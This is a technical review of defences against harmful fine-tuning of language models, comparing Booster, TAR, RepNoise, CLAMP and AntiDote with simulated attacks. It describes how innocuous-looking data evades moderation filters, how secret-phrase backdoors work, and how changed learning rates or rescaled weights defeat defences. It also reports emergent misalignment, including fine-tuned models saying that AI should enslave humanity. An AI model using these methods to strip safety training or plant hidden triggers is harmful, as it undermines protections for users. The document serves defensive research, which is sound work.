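Attackers can also write data to get past a provider's filters. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations by hand that contained no toxic or sensitive words. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the researchers' GPT-4 grader flagged any of them. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on these examples for ten passes, the share of its replies graded most harmful rose from 0% to 87.3%, almost as high as after training on ten explicitly harmful examples.

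A defender cannot assume that someone can recognise a harmful example by reading it. Filters had trouble even with openly harmful answers. Of 100 such answers, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21 and two other tools flagged 17 and 27, although the GPT-4 grader flagged all of them. Filters have probably improved since those tests in 2023, but Gong and colleagues still found that well-known filters were not very accurate, and that the harmful examples they missed were enough to undermine safety training.

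In other attacks of this kind, the harmful text is written in a code (described in Hu and colleagues' review of earlier work) or forms a small part of an otherwise ordinary answer. An attacker can also make the harmful behaviour hard to detect after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Its replies received the worst grade 4.2% of the time without the phrase and 63.3% of the time with it. A provider who tested this model with harmful prompts that lacked the phrase would have thought it nearly safe.

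A provider's records of past uploads are a limited source of attack data. They show what real users chose to upload, but the provider can label only the attacks it detected. A simulated attack set built from those would contain the clumsy attempts and leave out the successful ones.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

The attacks described so far produce a model that complies with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers call emergent misalignment.

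According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers recommended that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. The 20% figure is not comparable with a harmful score, because the questions did not ask for harmful help. For the same reason, a provider who tests only with harmful prompts could miss this misalignment.

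A question-and-answer attack set is a poor stand-in for training data such as flawed code, where the examples and the resulting harm concern different subjects. A defender would have to foresee that training on flawed code can lead a model to give violent advice. The defender also can't decide whether an example belongs in the set from its answer alone, because flawed code can be harmful or harmless as training data depending on the request that comes with it. Betley et al. found in *Emergent Misalignment* that the misalignment did not appear when the data gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson in computer security.

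Harmful training data sometimes looks harmless to a human reader. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on sequences of numbers that a misaligned model had generated. They first removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the training could still make the new model misaligned. Someone assembling harmful questions and answers would not include such sequences.

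The effects of narrow fine-tuning may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was broad but much stronger on some questions than on others. The activations (internal vectors) that each test question produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed the activations for training and test prompts in overlapping ways. A developer might therefore be able to identify vulnerable questions in advance, but would still not know which narrow dataset a future user will upload.

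### Training without harmful answers

The attacks above all use supervised fine-tuning, in which the dataset supplies the answers. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a reward, a rule or another model that scores whatever answer the model gives. For prompts uᵢ and a reward r, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

Σᵢ E[ r(uᵢ, a) ], with the answer a drawn from p(a | uᵢ; θ)

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A reward that favours compliance could therefore weaken refusals even if the attack set contains no harmful answers. Customers can already use this kind of training. Huang and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced it in December 2024.

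A question-and-answer attack set does not represent a user who fine-tunes with reinforcement learning, because that user supplies prompts and a reward but no answers. Booster, for example, needs the answers in its simulated attack set to compute its harmful loss h(θ). The defender could simulate reinforcement learning instead, but would have to guess the reward as well as the prompts. The simulation would also need much more computation, because it would have to generate and score new answers at every step instead of reading them from a file. Defences that train against supervised attacks may still help, since both kinds of training change the same parameters, but their harmful scores after supervised fine-tuning are not evidence that they do.

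Attackers with access to a model's parameters can use other methods that require no answers. Gong and colleagues tested one that uses only harmful and harmless prompts and changes how the model represents the harmful ones. It made three models considerably more harmful while largely preserving their performance on ordinary tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers was still the most powerful attack they tested, so working without answers probably weakens an attack.

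### Unknown amounts and training settings

A defender who correctly guesses the kind of attack data still won't know the amount. The harmful fraction p can be anything from 0 to 1, and the same fraction gives more harmful examples in a larger dataset. Hu and colleagues kept p at 0.1 and increased the user's dataset from 500 examples to 2,000, which raised the number of harmful examples from 50 to 200. Booster's harmful score rose from 3.8 to 33.6.

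Training settings also matter. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst grade when Qi and colleagues trained for longer on the ten conversations that moderation had not flagged.

| Passes through the data | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Llama-2-7b-Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 54.2 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 87.3 | 68.2 |

A defender who simulated three passes on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have thought this attack was weak. On Llama, the longest training was not the most damaging. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets was also generally more damaging with higher learning rates and smaller batches. The provider of a fine-tuning service can at least simulate the settings it will use, but the developer of an open-weight model has to guess which settings an attacker will use.

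The number of attackers to simulate multiplies with each setting that the defender wants to vary. Covering five kinds of data, three fractions of harmful data, three dataset sizes and three learning rates takes 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 simulated attackers. TAR used only six for biosecurity, and its 750 attacks would be enough to include each of the 135 five or six times. A defender can train on a random sample of the combinations, but this again depends on protection carrying over to attacks outside the sample.

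### What a defender cannot easily collect

Developers can easily predict some of the worst uses of a model but struggle to collect examples of them. Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, generally even when the purpose is to build a defence. This mainly affects developers of models that generate or interpret images, who cannot assemble a simulated attack set as they would for fraud or hate speech.

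Some governments are considering exceptions for testing. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law to let authorised bodies check whether AI models can produce such material. A simulated attack would require much broader permission, because the developer would have to keep a collection of illegal images and repeatedly train on it. A developer can more easily build a safe set for this subject, because it consists of text requests and refusals and needs no images.

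Material on dangerous biology and chemistry may be legal to possess, but a file that taught a model to help with a biological weapon would also be useful to a person trying to build one. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are related to the dangerous knowledge but not dangerous themselves. The WMDP questions are a proxy for testing. The TAR researchers used general texts on cell biology as a proxy in their simulated attacks on biosecurity.

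A model that resists relearning a proxy such as cell biology may also resist learning the more specific and dangerous material, but an experiment with the proxy alone cannot establish this, because the dangerous material might depend on parameters that the proxy does not affect. A proxy can also be so broad that the defence suppresses harmless biology. This may partly explain TAR's loss of accuracy on other subjects.

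The cost of attack data depends on what the attack is meant to achieve. To remove refusals, an attacker needs answers that comply with harmful requests, but they don't have to be correct. Qi and colleagues wrote ten effective examples by hand, so a defender can write a few too. To teach the model something it does not know, an attacker needs correct answers. A specialist would have to write or check every answer about, for example, making a toxin, and few specialists are available for this work. A defender who saves money by using wrong answers is simulating an attack on refusals, which may be a poor imitation of an attack that adds knowledge. Another language model could write the answers more cheaply, but someone would still have to check them.

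Even a defender who has good attack data may not want to publish it. An attacker could use a well-made attack set as it is, or learn from it which attacks the defender has prepared for and choose a different one. Researchers have handled these risks in different ways. He et al. put their code and data online, the TAR researchers kept their chemistry texts private, and Qi et al. told OpenAI about their results before publication. But when researchers withhold data, others cannot check whether a defence works or compare it with their own on equal terms.

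Attack data is riskiest to publish when it is hardest to replace with a public source. Anyone can already download BeaverTails, so another collection of insults and shoplifting advice would give attackers little, but a set of correct answers about pathogens would help them a great deal.

### The argument that simulation is infeasible, and the reply

Hu and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that defenders should stop simulating attacks. A simulation can cover only a fixed description of what the attacker may do (a bounded threat model), and real attackers need not stay within it. Defenders do not know what the attack data will be like, so they cannot build an ideal harmful dataset, and any harmful data they did collect would not reproduce the variety of real attacks. Hu and colleagues add that training on simulated attacks takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

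This argument is much stronger as a reason to think attacks are hard to predict than as a reason to think attack data is hard to collect. Hu and colleagues' defence needs a safe set, which they take from an extended version of BeaverTails. That source also contains harmful answers to the same kinds of question, so a provider who can obtain the safe set can also obtain harmful data, at least for everyday harms. A defender also does not need an "ideal" simulated attack set, since an imperfect one might still give useful protection.

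Researchers who favour simulating attacks start from the data that is available. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has one set of harmful prompts with harmful answers and another with safe answers, and notes that both are in public sources such as BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues describe this as the usual assumption in the field. They require the defender's harmful examples to differ from the attacker's, because a defence would be meaningless if the defender already had the attack data.

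Two sets can meet that requirement and still come from the same source. *Surgery*, which tests a defence that acts during the user's fine-tuning job, takes both its simulated harmful data and its attack data from one version of BeaverTails. The defence improved on earlier ones by 5.90 points on test prompts from BeaverTails, 11.25 points on HarmBench and 9.55 points on SorryBench. These results suggest that the benefit extends to unfamiliar questions, but they don't show whether it would hold if the attack data came from a different source.

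A better reply is that the defender does not need a copy of the attack, because the simulated attack set only has to teach the model a resistance that transfers to other data. This may be possible, since fine-tuning on one harmful topic weakens refusals on others, which suggests that the topics share some mechanism inside the model. The overlapping changes that Zhang and colleagues measured are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues themselves argue that harmful data from different domains is alike in that a model with safety training assigns a high loss to all of it. Their defence uses this to recognise harmful examples in a user's upload. If harmful datasets are alike in this way, training against one might protect against others.

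However, an attack that spreads widely does not imply a defence that does. Suppose that the strength of a model's refusals on every topic is

r = x · y

where x and y are two parameters that both start at 1. One kind of attack data lowers x and another kind lowers y. Either can bring r to 0, so each attack removes refusals on every topic. A defender who simulates only the attack on x might succeed in making x almost impossible to change. An attacker who lowers y would still remove every refusal, as easily as before. Real models have billions of parameters and the overlap between attacks is probably partial, but the example shows that evidence about attacks cannot settle the question.

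The observation about high loss has a similar limitation. Hu and colleagues use it after the user's data has arrived, when they only need to recognise harmful examples. A simulation-based defence has to prepare the parameters before the data exists, which might be hard even if harmful examples are easy to recognise once they arrive.

### What evidence would decide the question

The disagreement is about how well protection transfers, which researchers can measure. They would train a defence on one simulated attack set and then attack it with data of another kind, from a source the defender had not used. They would also attack an undefended model with the same data, and a third model whose defence had trained on matching data. If the harmful scores are H_mismatched, H_undefended and H_matched, the share of the protection that transfers is

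T = (H_undefended − H_mismatched) / (H_undefended − H_matched)

For example, suppose the undefended model scores 60 and the model defended with matching data scores 10. If the model with the mismatched defence scores 20, T is 40/50, or 0.8, and most of the protection has transferred. If it scores 55, T is 0.1, and the simulation has achieved little against this attack. The number of harmful examples and the training settings must be the same for all three models, since a change in either could be mistaken for a failure to transfer. T is meaningful only if the matched defence works, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

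The experiment should leave one kind of attack out of the simulated set, add the other kinds one at a time, and measure T for the missing kind after each addition, since a single value of T would not be enough. If T kept rising, collecting more varied public data would be worthwhile, and the reply to Hu and colleagues would be largely right. If T stayed low however many kinds the defender added, Hu and colleagues' argument would hold for that kind of attack. The attackers in these experiments should know which data the defender used, since a real attacker can read the papers and download BeaverTails.

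When few people are allowed to handle the attack data, an authorised laboratory could train the defence on a public proxy, attack the defended model with the restricted data, and publish only the scores. This would test how well the proxy substitutes for the restricted data without releasing anything dangerous.

How well protection transfers may well depend on the kind of attack. It could transfer well from one set of harmful questions and answers to another, but poorly to attacks that use harmless-looking lists or reinforcement learning. Training on simulated attacks would then be a reasonable defence against people who fine-tune on openly harmful text, but a provider would need another defence for customers whose data looks innocent.

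## Does the protection hold when the real attack differs from the simulated one?

The protection holds only partly. Defences that train on simulated attacks usually resist new harmful examples from the source they trained on, as long as there are not too many. They resist less well when the examples come from another source, and an attacker can sometimes remove most of the protection just by changing the training settings. The evidence is limited because most researchers take the simulated attacks and the test attacks from the same collection.

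### New examples from the same source

The Booster experiments follow the usual design. Huang and colleagues put different harmful examples in the simulated attack set and in the user's upload, but took both from the same dataset, BeaverTails.

Testing a defence on attack data drawn from the same dataset as its training data can reveal whether it has only memorised its training examples. It cannot show how the defence would do against a different dataset, because the two samples have so much in common. Their questions come from the same pool of prompts, the same 14 categories define what counts as harm, and the same annotators decided which answers were unsafe. BeaverTails also has almost six question-answer pairs for each prompt, so if a researcher divides the pairs at random, the same question can appear in both samples with different answers.

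A larger sample from the same bag does not solve this. Suppose that a defence depends on the average gradient of the harmful data. Let g_P be the average over the defender's source P, g_Q the average over the attacker's source Q, and ĝ the average over the n examples that the defender has drawn from P. If the draws are independent, the expected squared error in the defender's picture of the attack is

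E‖ĝ − g_Q‖² = ‖g_P − g_Q‖² + σ²/n

where σ² measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. Going from 50 examples to 5,000 makes the second term a hundred times smaller and leaves the first term unchanged. When both sides use BeaverTails, the first term is zero and only the second matters.

This is a simplification, since Booster recomputes harmful gradients at every training step. But it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that 50 harmful examples from BeaverTails protected a model almost as well as 5,000 when the attack data also came from BeaverTails. Perhaps no number of BeaverTails examples would be enough to protect a model against attack data from another source.

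Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limit for RepNoise. They claim that it works against kinds of harm not used in its training, provided that these come from the same distribution as the attack set. Their formal condition for generalization requires resistance only to another part of the same dataset, and omits the cross-domain version from the earlier work on immunization.

The RepNoise experiments also included a second domain. The researchers trained models on 351 examples of highly toxic text and then asked them to continue toxic prompts. An automatic toxicity rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.24 to as much as 0.74 for the undefended model but never exceeded 0.07 for the RepNoise model after an attack. Given the restriction that Rosati and colleagues place on their claim, this is evidence that RepNoise can work in two domains, but not that a defence trained on harmful questions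 would protect a model against toxic text.

### Booster against data from other sources

Hu and colleagues, who think defenders should stop simulating attacks, tested Booster against data that its simulated attack set did not represent. They kept the film-review task, the Llama2-7B model and the upload of 1,000 examples, but replaced the harmful part of the upload. In some runs, the harmful examples came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from a language model, and in others from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. They also tried Qi and colleagues' identity-shifting attack, in which every training example starts with a prompt that gives the model a different persona.

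| Harmful part of the upload | Booster's harmful score, p = 0.1 | Booster's harmful score, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 8.3 | 40.6 |
| Identity-shifting attack | 16.2 | 48.4 |
| AdvBench | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 26.8 | 28.4 |

At p = 0.1, switching the attack data from BeaverTails to another source more than doubles the harmful score, and switching to RealToxicityPrompts more than triples it, as one would expect if Booster's protection were specific to BeaverTails. At p = 0.3, however, BeaverTails, the source used in Booster's simulated attacks, does more damage than either of the unfamiliar sources. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 32.3 points to the score with BeaverTails, but less than two with either of the others.

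The test prompts may explain part of this. Harmful scores in these experiments come from answers to BeaverTails questions, so an attacker who trains on BeaverTails is training the model on the kind of question the test uses. Training a model to continue toxic sentences may only slightly change how it answers questions about fraud or burglary, however many examples the attacker uses. If so, the low scores at p = 0.3 are due more to the weakness of the attack than to the defence.

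An undefended model would settle the matter, but Hu and colleagues report undefended scores only for ordinary BeaverTails attacks, and only up to p = 0.2. The measure T from the previous section shows how much depends on the missing number. T is the share of a matched defence's protection that survives when the defence has trained on the wrong data. Suppose that a version of Booster trained on RealToxicityPrompts would have scored 8.3 against that source at p = 0.1. If the undefended model would have scored 60, then

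T = (60 − 26.8) / (60 − 8.3) = 0.64

and Booster kept most of its protection. If the undefended model would have scored 28, T is 0.06 and Booster kept almost none. The published scores are compatible with either.

The amount of harmful data explains more of Booster's failures than the data's source does. Hu and colleagues varied the amount by changing the harmful fraction (p) in an upload of 1,000 examples and, separately, by changing the upload size with p fixed at 0.1. The two series can be compared by ordering the results by the number of harmful examples.

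| Harmful examples from BeaverTails | Score with 1,000 examples in total | Score with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 150 | 14.2 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 25.5 | 33.6 |
| 800 | 76.3 | 68.8 |
| 1,000 | 76.6 | 73.4 |

Eight hundred harmful examples do almost as much damage when they make up a tenth of the upload as when they make up four fifths of it, so a provider can't assume that a large upload is safe because only a small fraction of it is harmful. With 1,000 examples in total, the score reaches 77.2 when half of them are harmful (p = 0.5) and stays between 75 and 78 at higher fractions. An undefended model would probably score close to this.

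Booster's advantage also shrinks as the attack grows, even when the attack uses the kind of data Booster trained on. It lowers the harmful score by 78% relative to the undefended model at p = 0.05, but by only 59% at p = 0.2. Part of what looks like poor generalization is therefore a weakness that also appears against the simulated kind of attack. A defence that fails against 500 examples of the kind it trained on would presumably also fail against 500 well-chosen examples of another kind, so the second failure doesn't have to be explained by the mismatch.

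The identity-shifting attack, which uses harmful examples with altered prompts, fits this reading. Compared with the ordinary attack, it doubles Booster's score at p = 0.1 but barely changes it at p = 0.6 (77.4 against 76.9). Once there is enough harmful data to defeat the defence outright, changing the form of that data makes little difference.

The harmless part of the upload can also differ from what the developer expected. With p = 0.3, Booster scored 40.6 when the user's task was classifying film reviews, and 45.8 and 52.6 when it was one of two tasks that turn structured data into text. These differences are smaller than the effect of adding harmful examples, and the scores without the defence are again missing.

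Hu and colleagues were comparing Booster with their own method, which scored below 2 in all these tests. They give no measure of how much each figure varies between runs. The large differences in the tables are safe to rely on, but the difference between 18.2 and 19.5 is not.

### Changing one part of the attack at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran better-controlled experiments, mostly on image models, in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They attacked defended and undefended models in the same way, then changed the data, the training settings or the starting weights and attacked both again. The results for the undefended models show how strong each new attack is, and the Booster tests lack this information.

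In their main experiments, Li and colleagues tested two defences against a mild harm, the imitation of an artist's style. A developer wants to release Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, without letting people teach it to imitate a particular artist. The attacker fine-tunes it on 20 pictures in that artist's style. Both defences simulate this attack. IMMA starts from a model that has lost the style and changes its parameters so that the simulated fine-tuning ends with a high loss. CLAMP tries to shape the whole course of fine-tuning so that even a long attack makes little progress towards the style.

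Li and colleagues measure protection with the similarity gap ratio (SGR), which the researchers behind IMMA had introduced:

SGR = 100 × [U(M_prim) − U(M_immu)] / U(M_prim)

Here M_prim is the model without the defence, M_immu is the defended model, and U measures how well each performs the unwanted task after the attack. The ratio is high if the defence works, zero if the attacker does equally well with either model, and negative if the defended model is easier to misuse.

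For pictures, U is the similarity between the attacked model's output and a set of reference pictures, measured in three ways. For Van Gogh's style and the IMMA defence, one measure gives 0.488 for the undefended model and 0.352 for the defended one, so the ratio is 27.9. The other two give ratios of 3.6 and 21.4, and the reported figure is the average, 17.6. The ratio measures the drop in similarity, not the percentage of attacks that IMMA stopped. It could never come near 100, because pictures in the wrong style still resemble the reference pictures to some extent. It is more useful for comparing different attacks on the same defence.

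The table gives the averages over the five artists in the study. Within each column, the defences are the same and only the attack changes.

| Change to the attack | IMMA, average SGR | CLAMP, average SGR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| New pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| New text prompts | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Small pixel changes computed from the defended model | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| All three data changes | 6.2 | 15.5 |
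| Learning rate ten times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting weights rescaled by a factor of ten | 8.1 | 9.6 |

All the changes reduce the average protection, but individual results vary a good deal. With Van Gogh's style, new pictures lower IMMA's ratio only from 17.6 to 15.5, which is within the variation between runs, while new prompts lower it to 6.5. With Kelly McKernan's style, all three data changes together lower CLAMP's ratio only from 37.2 to 31.9, but they lower IMMA's from 23.6 to −1.5, which is slightly worse than no defence. How much protection survives a change of data depends on the defence and the artist, and a defender has no obvious way to predict this from Li and colleagues' results.

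It seems fairly clear that new prompts avoided much of the protection because it was attached to the artist's name. In the simulated attack, each picture has a caption containing that name. Li and colleagues kept the pictures but used captions that described the style without naming anyone. They also found that, in the parts of the model that connect text to images, the defence had amplified the signal from the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names and about 1 for random directions.

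This is a concrete case of the problem in the earlier two-parameter example, where the defender moved x and the attacker used y. The simulated attack always included the name, so the optimiser could lower its loss by interfering with the name, without producing a more general defence. Any feature that all the simulated examples share, but that real attacks might lack, makes the same shortcut possible. For a language model, that feature might be the question-and-answer format or the way harmful answers usually begin.

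### Training settings and starting weights

The largest losses in the table come from attacks that use exactly the data the defender had expected. Raising the learning rate tenfold reduces IMMA's average ratio from 20.0 to 3.5. Li and colleagues suggest that larger steps carry the model out of the region of parameters where the defence has an effect. Their measurements support the idea that the defence is what fails. The higher learning rate raised the defended model's similarity to the reference pictures by 0.100 on average for IMMA and 0.127 for CLAMP, while the undefended model's similarity fell by 0.009. (Defenders who anticipated a change of prompt or learning rate regained little.)

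MIMA, which is related to IMMA and protects several artists' styles at once, did even worse. Its average ratio over four groups of artists fell from 20.8 to 8.2 with new prompts, and to −5.3 with the tenfold learning rate.

The effect of changing the starting weights is less intuitive, because the model can learn at a different speed even though its outputs stay the same. Suppose a model's output depends on two parameters, a and b, only through their product. The product is 6 both when a = 2 and b = 3 and when a = 20 and b = 0.3, so the two models give the same answers. If a training step raises b by 0.1, the product becomes 6.2 in the first model and 8.0 in the second.

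A simulation-based defence makes learning slow from one set of parameters. An attacker who has the parameters can move to an equivalent set before training, and learning may not be slow from there. When Li and colleagues did something of this kind to the image generator, CLAMP's average ratio fell from 29.5 to 9.6. Customers of a fine-tuning service cannot change the parameters in this way, and they can choose a learning rate only if the provider lets them, so these results matter most for open-weight models.

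Changing the settings also weakened defences for image classifiers. One of these defences, CondNum, concentrates a classifier's internal features in a few directions, which slows down anyone training a new classifier on top of them. When an attacker used a training algorithm with a separate step size for each parameter, CondNum's ratio fell from 35.6 to 10.1 on a set of vehicle photographs, and from 21.0 to about 14.5 on another set of cars.

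### A direct measurement of transfer

One of the CondNum experiments comes close to the ideal test described in the previous section. It compares an undefended model, a matched defence and a mismatched defence under the same attack. Li and colleagues trained the matched defence on real photographs and the mismatched one on synthetic pictures, which an image generator made from only the class names. In every case, the attacker then trained on the real photographs.

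Because the attack and the undefended model are the same for both versions, T is approximately the mismatched ratio divided by the matched one.

| Images | SGR, defence trained on real photographs | SGR, defence trained on synthetic pictures | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 21.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| VMMRdb-196 (vehicles) | 35.6 | 6.5 | 0.18 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6 | −5.0 | not meaningful |

Between a fifth and a third of the protection transferred on the two vehicle datasets. On the flower dataset, the matched defence had too little effect for T to be interpretable. This mismatch is mild by the standards of harmful fine-tuning, because the synthetic pictures were meant to show the same classes as the real ones. The mismatch is much larger when a language-model defender trains on harmful questions and the attacker uploads innocent-looking lists.

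These ratios are averages over several points in the attacker's training, and they overstate the protection that the mismatched defence gave by the end. After 50 passes through the car photographs, the attacker's accuracy was 33.0% with the mismatched defence, the same as with no defence, compared with 28.1% with the matched one. The mismatched defence therefore only delayed the attacker, who could overcome it by continuing to train. Rosati and colleagues call this kind of protection weak resistance.

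### How far the image results apply to language models

Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three small language models of 1.5 to 2.6 billion parameters. They took all the data from SG-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and used 596 examples to build the defence, 238 for the attack and 358 to test the result. This experiment shares the weakness of the Booster design, because the attack data was new to the defence but came from the same source.

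For the altered attack, the researchers computed a short string of text from the defended model's gradients and attached it to every request in the attack set. They changed nothing else, including the harmful answers. After the ordinary attack, between 0.56% and 4.81% of the defended models' answers were harmful, depending on the model and on which of two classifiers judged the answers. After the altered attack, between 59.84% and 82.34% were harmful. Random strings selected from a very large number of candidates did much less damage, so the attacker's access to the model's parameters mattered.

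The altered data also made the attack far stronger against undefended models. For one model, with one of the classifiers, the altered attack produced harmful answers 59.8% of the time with the defence and 57.8% without it. The ordinary attack had produced them 1.2% of the time with the defence, and the reported ratio implies only about 6% without it. So CLAMP had looked good partly because the ordinary attack rarely worked even on undefended models, and the defence no longer made a difference once the attack became effective.

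The experiment shows that a protected language model can lose its protection when only the requests change. It does not test whether a defence trained on one kind of harm, or on one collection of harmful answers, works against another. An ordinary customer of a fine-tuning service could not compute the strings this way, because that requires the model's parameters.

Some of the image results probably carry over to language models better than others. The effect of the artist's name may be peculiar to image generators, where one or two words in a caption identify the unwanted ability. Refusals in a language model cover many subjects and have no such label. The results on learning rates and starting weights are more likely to hold, because they depend on general properties of training by gradient steps, which language models share. There is less reason to expect effects of the same size, because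 Li and colleagues did not test Booster, TAR or RepNoise, and losing a painting style is a poor stand-in for refusing to help with a crime.

### Independent tests of open-weight defences

In their paper on Booster, Huang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Qi and others and by Rosati and others suggesting that TAR and RepNoise fail against some attacks. Huang and colleagues describe these attacks as corner cases. If that were right, an attacker would need luck or unusual skill to find one.

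Later testing makes the failures look more ordinary. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including fine-tuning on openly harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and training in other languages. For each model and attack, they automatically searched 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most damaging one. This reasonably imitates an attacker who has downloaded a model, because they can run many attacks in private and need only one to work.

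They ignored any attack that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Without this rule, a model that complied with every request but had lost most of its knowledge would count as dangerous. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Under this measure, a defence like CTRAP that ruins the attacked model would get credit for doing so.

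For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. The released TAR model did best of these five, with a highest score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

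Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using the settings each defence's inventors had recommended. With Booster, the average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

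These tests changed the data, the amount of training and the settings at once, so they can't show which mismatch caused the damage. They do help show whether better defence settings would have helped, because the researchers tuned Booster and a second implementation of TAR against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and then attacked the tuned models again.

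Against the weak attack, tuning worked well in some cases. Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the version of Llama-3-8B without instruction training. TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength version of the same kind of attack, no combination of defence and settings brought the score below 0.82.

These results resemble those of Hu and colleagues, but they come from newer models and use a different measure of harm. Booster can protect a model well against a small amount of harmful data, especially on Qwen models, but it fails against a large amount. The good result on Qwen3-8B also came under favourable conditions, because the researchers chose the defence's settings after seeing the weak attack, whereas a developer releasing a model has to choose them before seeing any attack.

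How long a defence lasts depends a good deal on who tests it. A review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, notes that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers have tried to break the defences, the best have lasted several hundred steps. Designers usually choose the attacks for their own tests, and they naturally think of the ones they designed the defence to stop.

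Some attacks, such as altering a model's internal vectors while it answers, use no fine-tuning data, so no simulated attack set can represent them. The one such attack in TamperBench did comparatively little damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so fine-tuning remains the greater danger to them for now.

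## Can a defender generate the attack data it lacks?

A defender can generate far more attacks than it can collect, but each method depends on different assumptions about the attacker. A language model can write new harmful examples. A second network can learn to produce harmful changes to the model's parameters, so the defender doesn't need a separate dataset for every attack. The defender can also perturb the model's internal vectors, which requires no example attacks. Each method widens the range of simulated attacks, but the real attack may still fall outside it.

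### Harmful examples written by a model

A defender with a few harmful examples can use them to generate more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples made it comply with most other harmful requests, so a defender could fine-tune a private copy of its own model in the same way and have it write thousands of harmful answers.

However, a shortage of examples may not be the main problem, since Booster needed only about 50 when they came from the same source as the attack data. Generated examples help only if they differ from the defender's existing ones in the ways that an attacker's would.

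The quality of generated answers, like that of answers written by people, matters mainly when the defender wants to suppress dangerous knowledge. A model may be unable to write correct answers about a toxin, and if it can, the result is the hazardous file that the defender wanted to avoid keeping.

Coverage is harder, because the defender can ask for other languages, formats or subjects but has to think of each variation first. A generator that is asked for harmful answers will not produce the harmless-looking lists that weakened refusals in He and colleagues' experiments. The defender could instead generate ordinary-looking data, fine-tune a copy of the model on each batch, and keep the batches that make the copy less safe. This could find attacks that nobody had predicted, but testing 1,000 batches would take 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

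Most of the protection disappeared when Li and colleagues used synthetic pictures to train an image-classifier defence, even though the defender knew the name of every class the attacker would use. Text may behave differently, but the defender of a language model usually knows less about the attack than this defender did.

### AntiDote: an adversary that learns

Whatever data an attacker uses, fine-tuning ends in a change to the model's parameters. A defender could therefore generate the changes and skip the data. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025), in *AntiDote*, train a second network, the adversary, to do this. (An unrelated method called Antidote repairs models after fine-tuning.)

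The adversary produces low-rank patches. Each patch is the product of two thin matrices and is added to one of the model's weight matrices. The adversary has far fewer entries to choose in the thin matrices than it would in the full weight matrix. Many people fine-tune models this way because it takes fewer computing resources.

To make an attack, the defender gives the model a harmful prompt x and records the internal vectors in the layers under attack. The adversary takes these vectors as input and produces a patch for each layer. With the patches in place, the defender calculates how strongly the model prefers the safe answer yₛ to the harmful answer yₕ:

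m = log p(yₛ | x) − log p(yₕ | x)

Training alternates between the two networks. For k steps, the defender holds the language model fixed and updates the adversary so that its patches make m smaller. For the next k steps, the defender holds the adversary fixed and updates the language model, through a patch of its own, to minimise

−log σ(m) + λ · L_CE + β · L_KL

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The first term is 2.13 when m = −2 and 0.13 when m = 2, so it rewards the model for preferring the safe answer despite the attack. L_CE is the usual loss on ordinary prompts and answers. L_KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from those of the original model. The defender removes the adversary's patches before calculating these last two terms. Sanyal and colleagues set λ to 0.8 and β to 0.3. At the end, the defender merges its own patch into the model and releases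 the result without the adversary.

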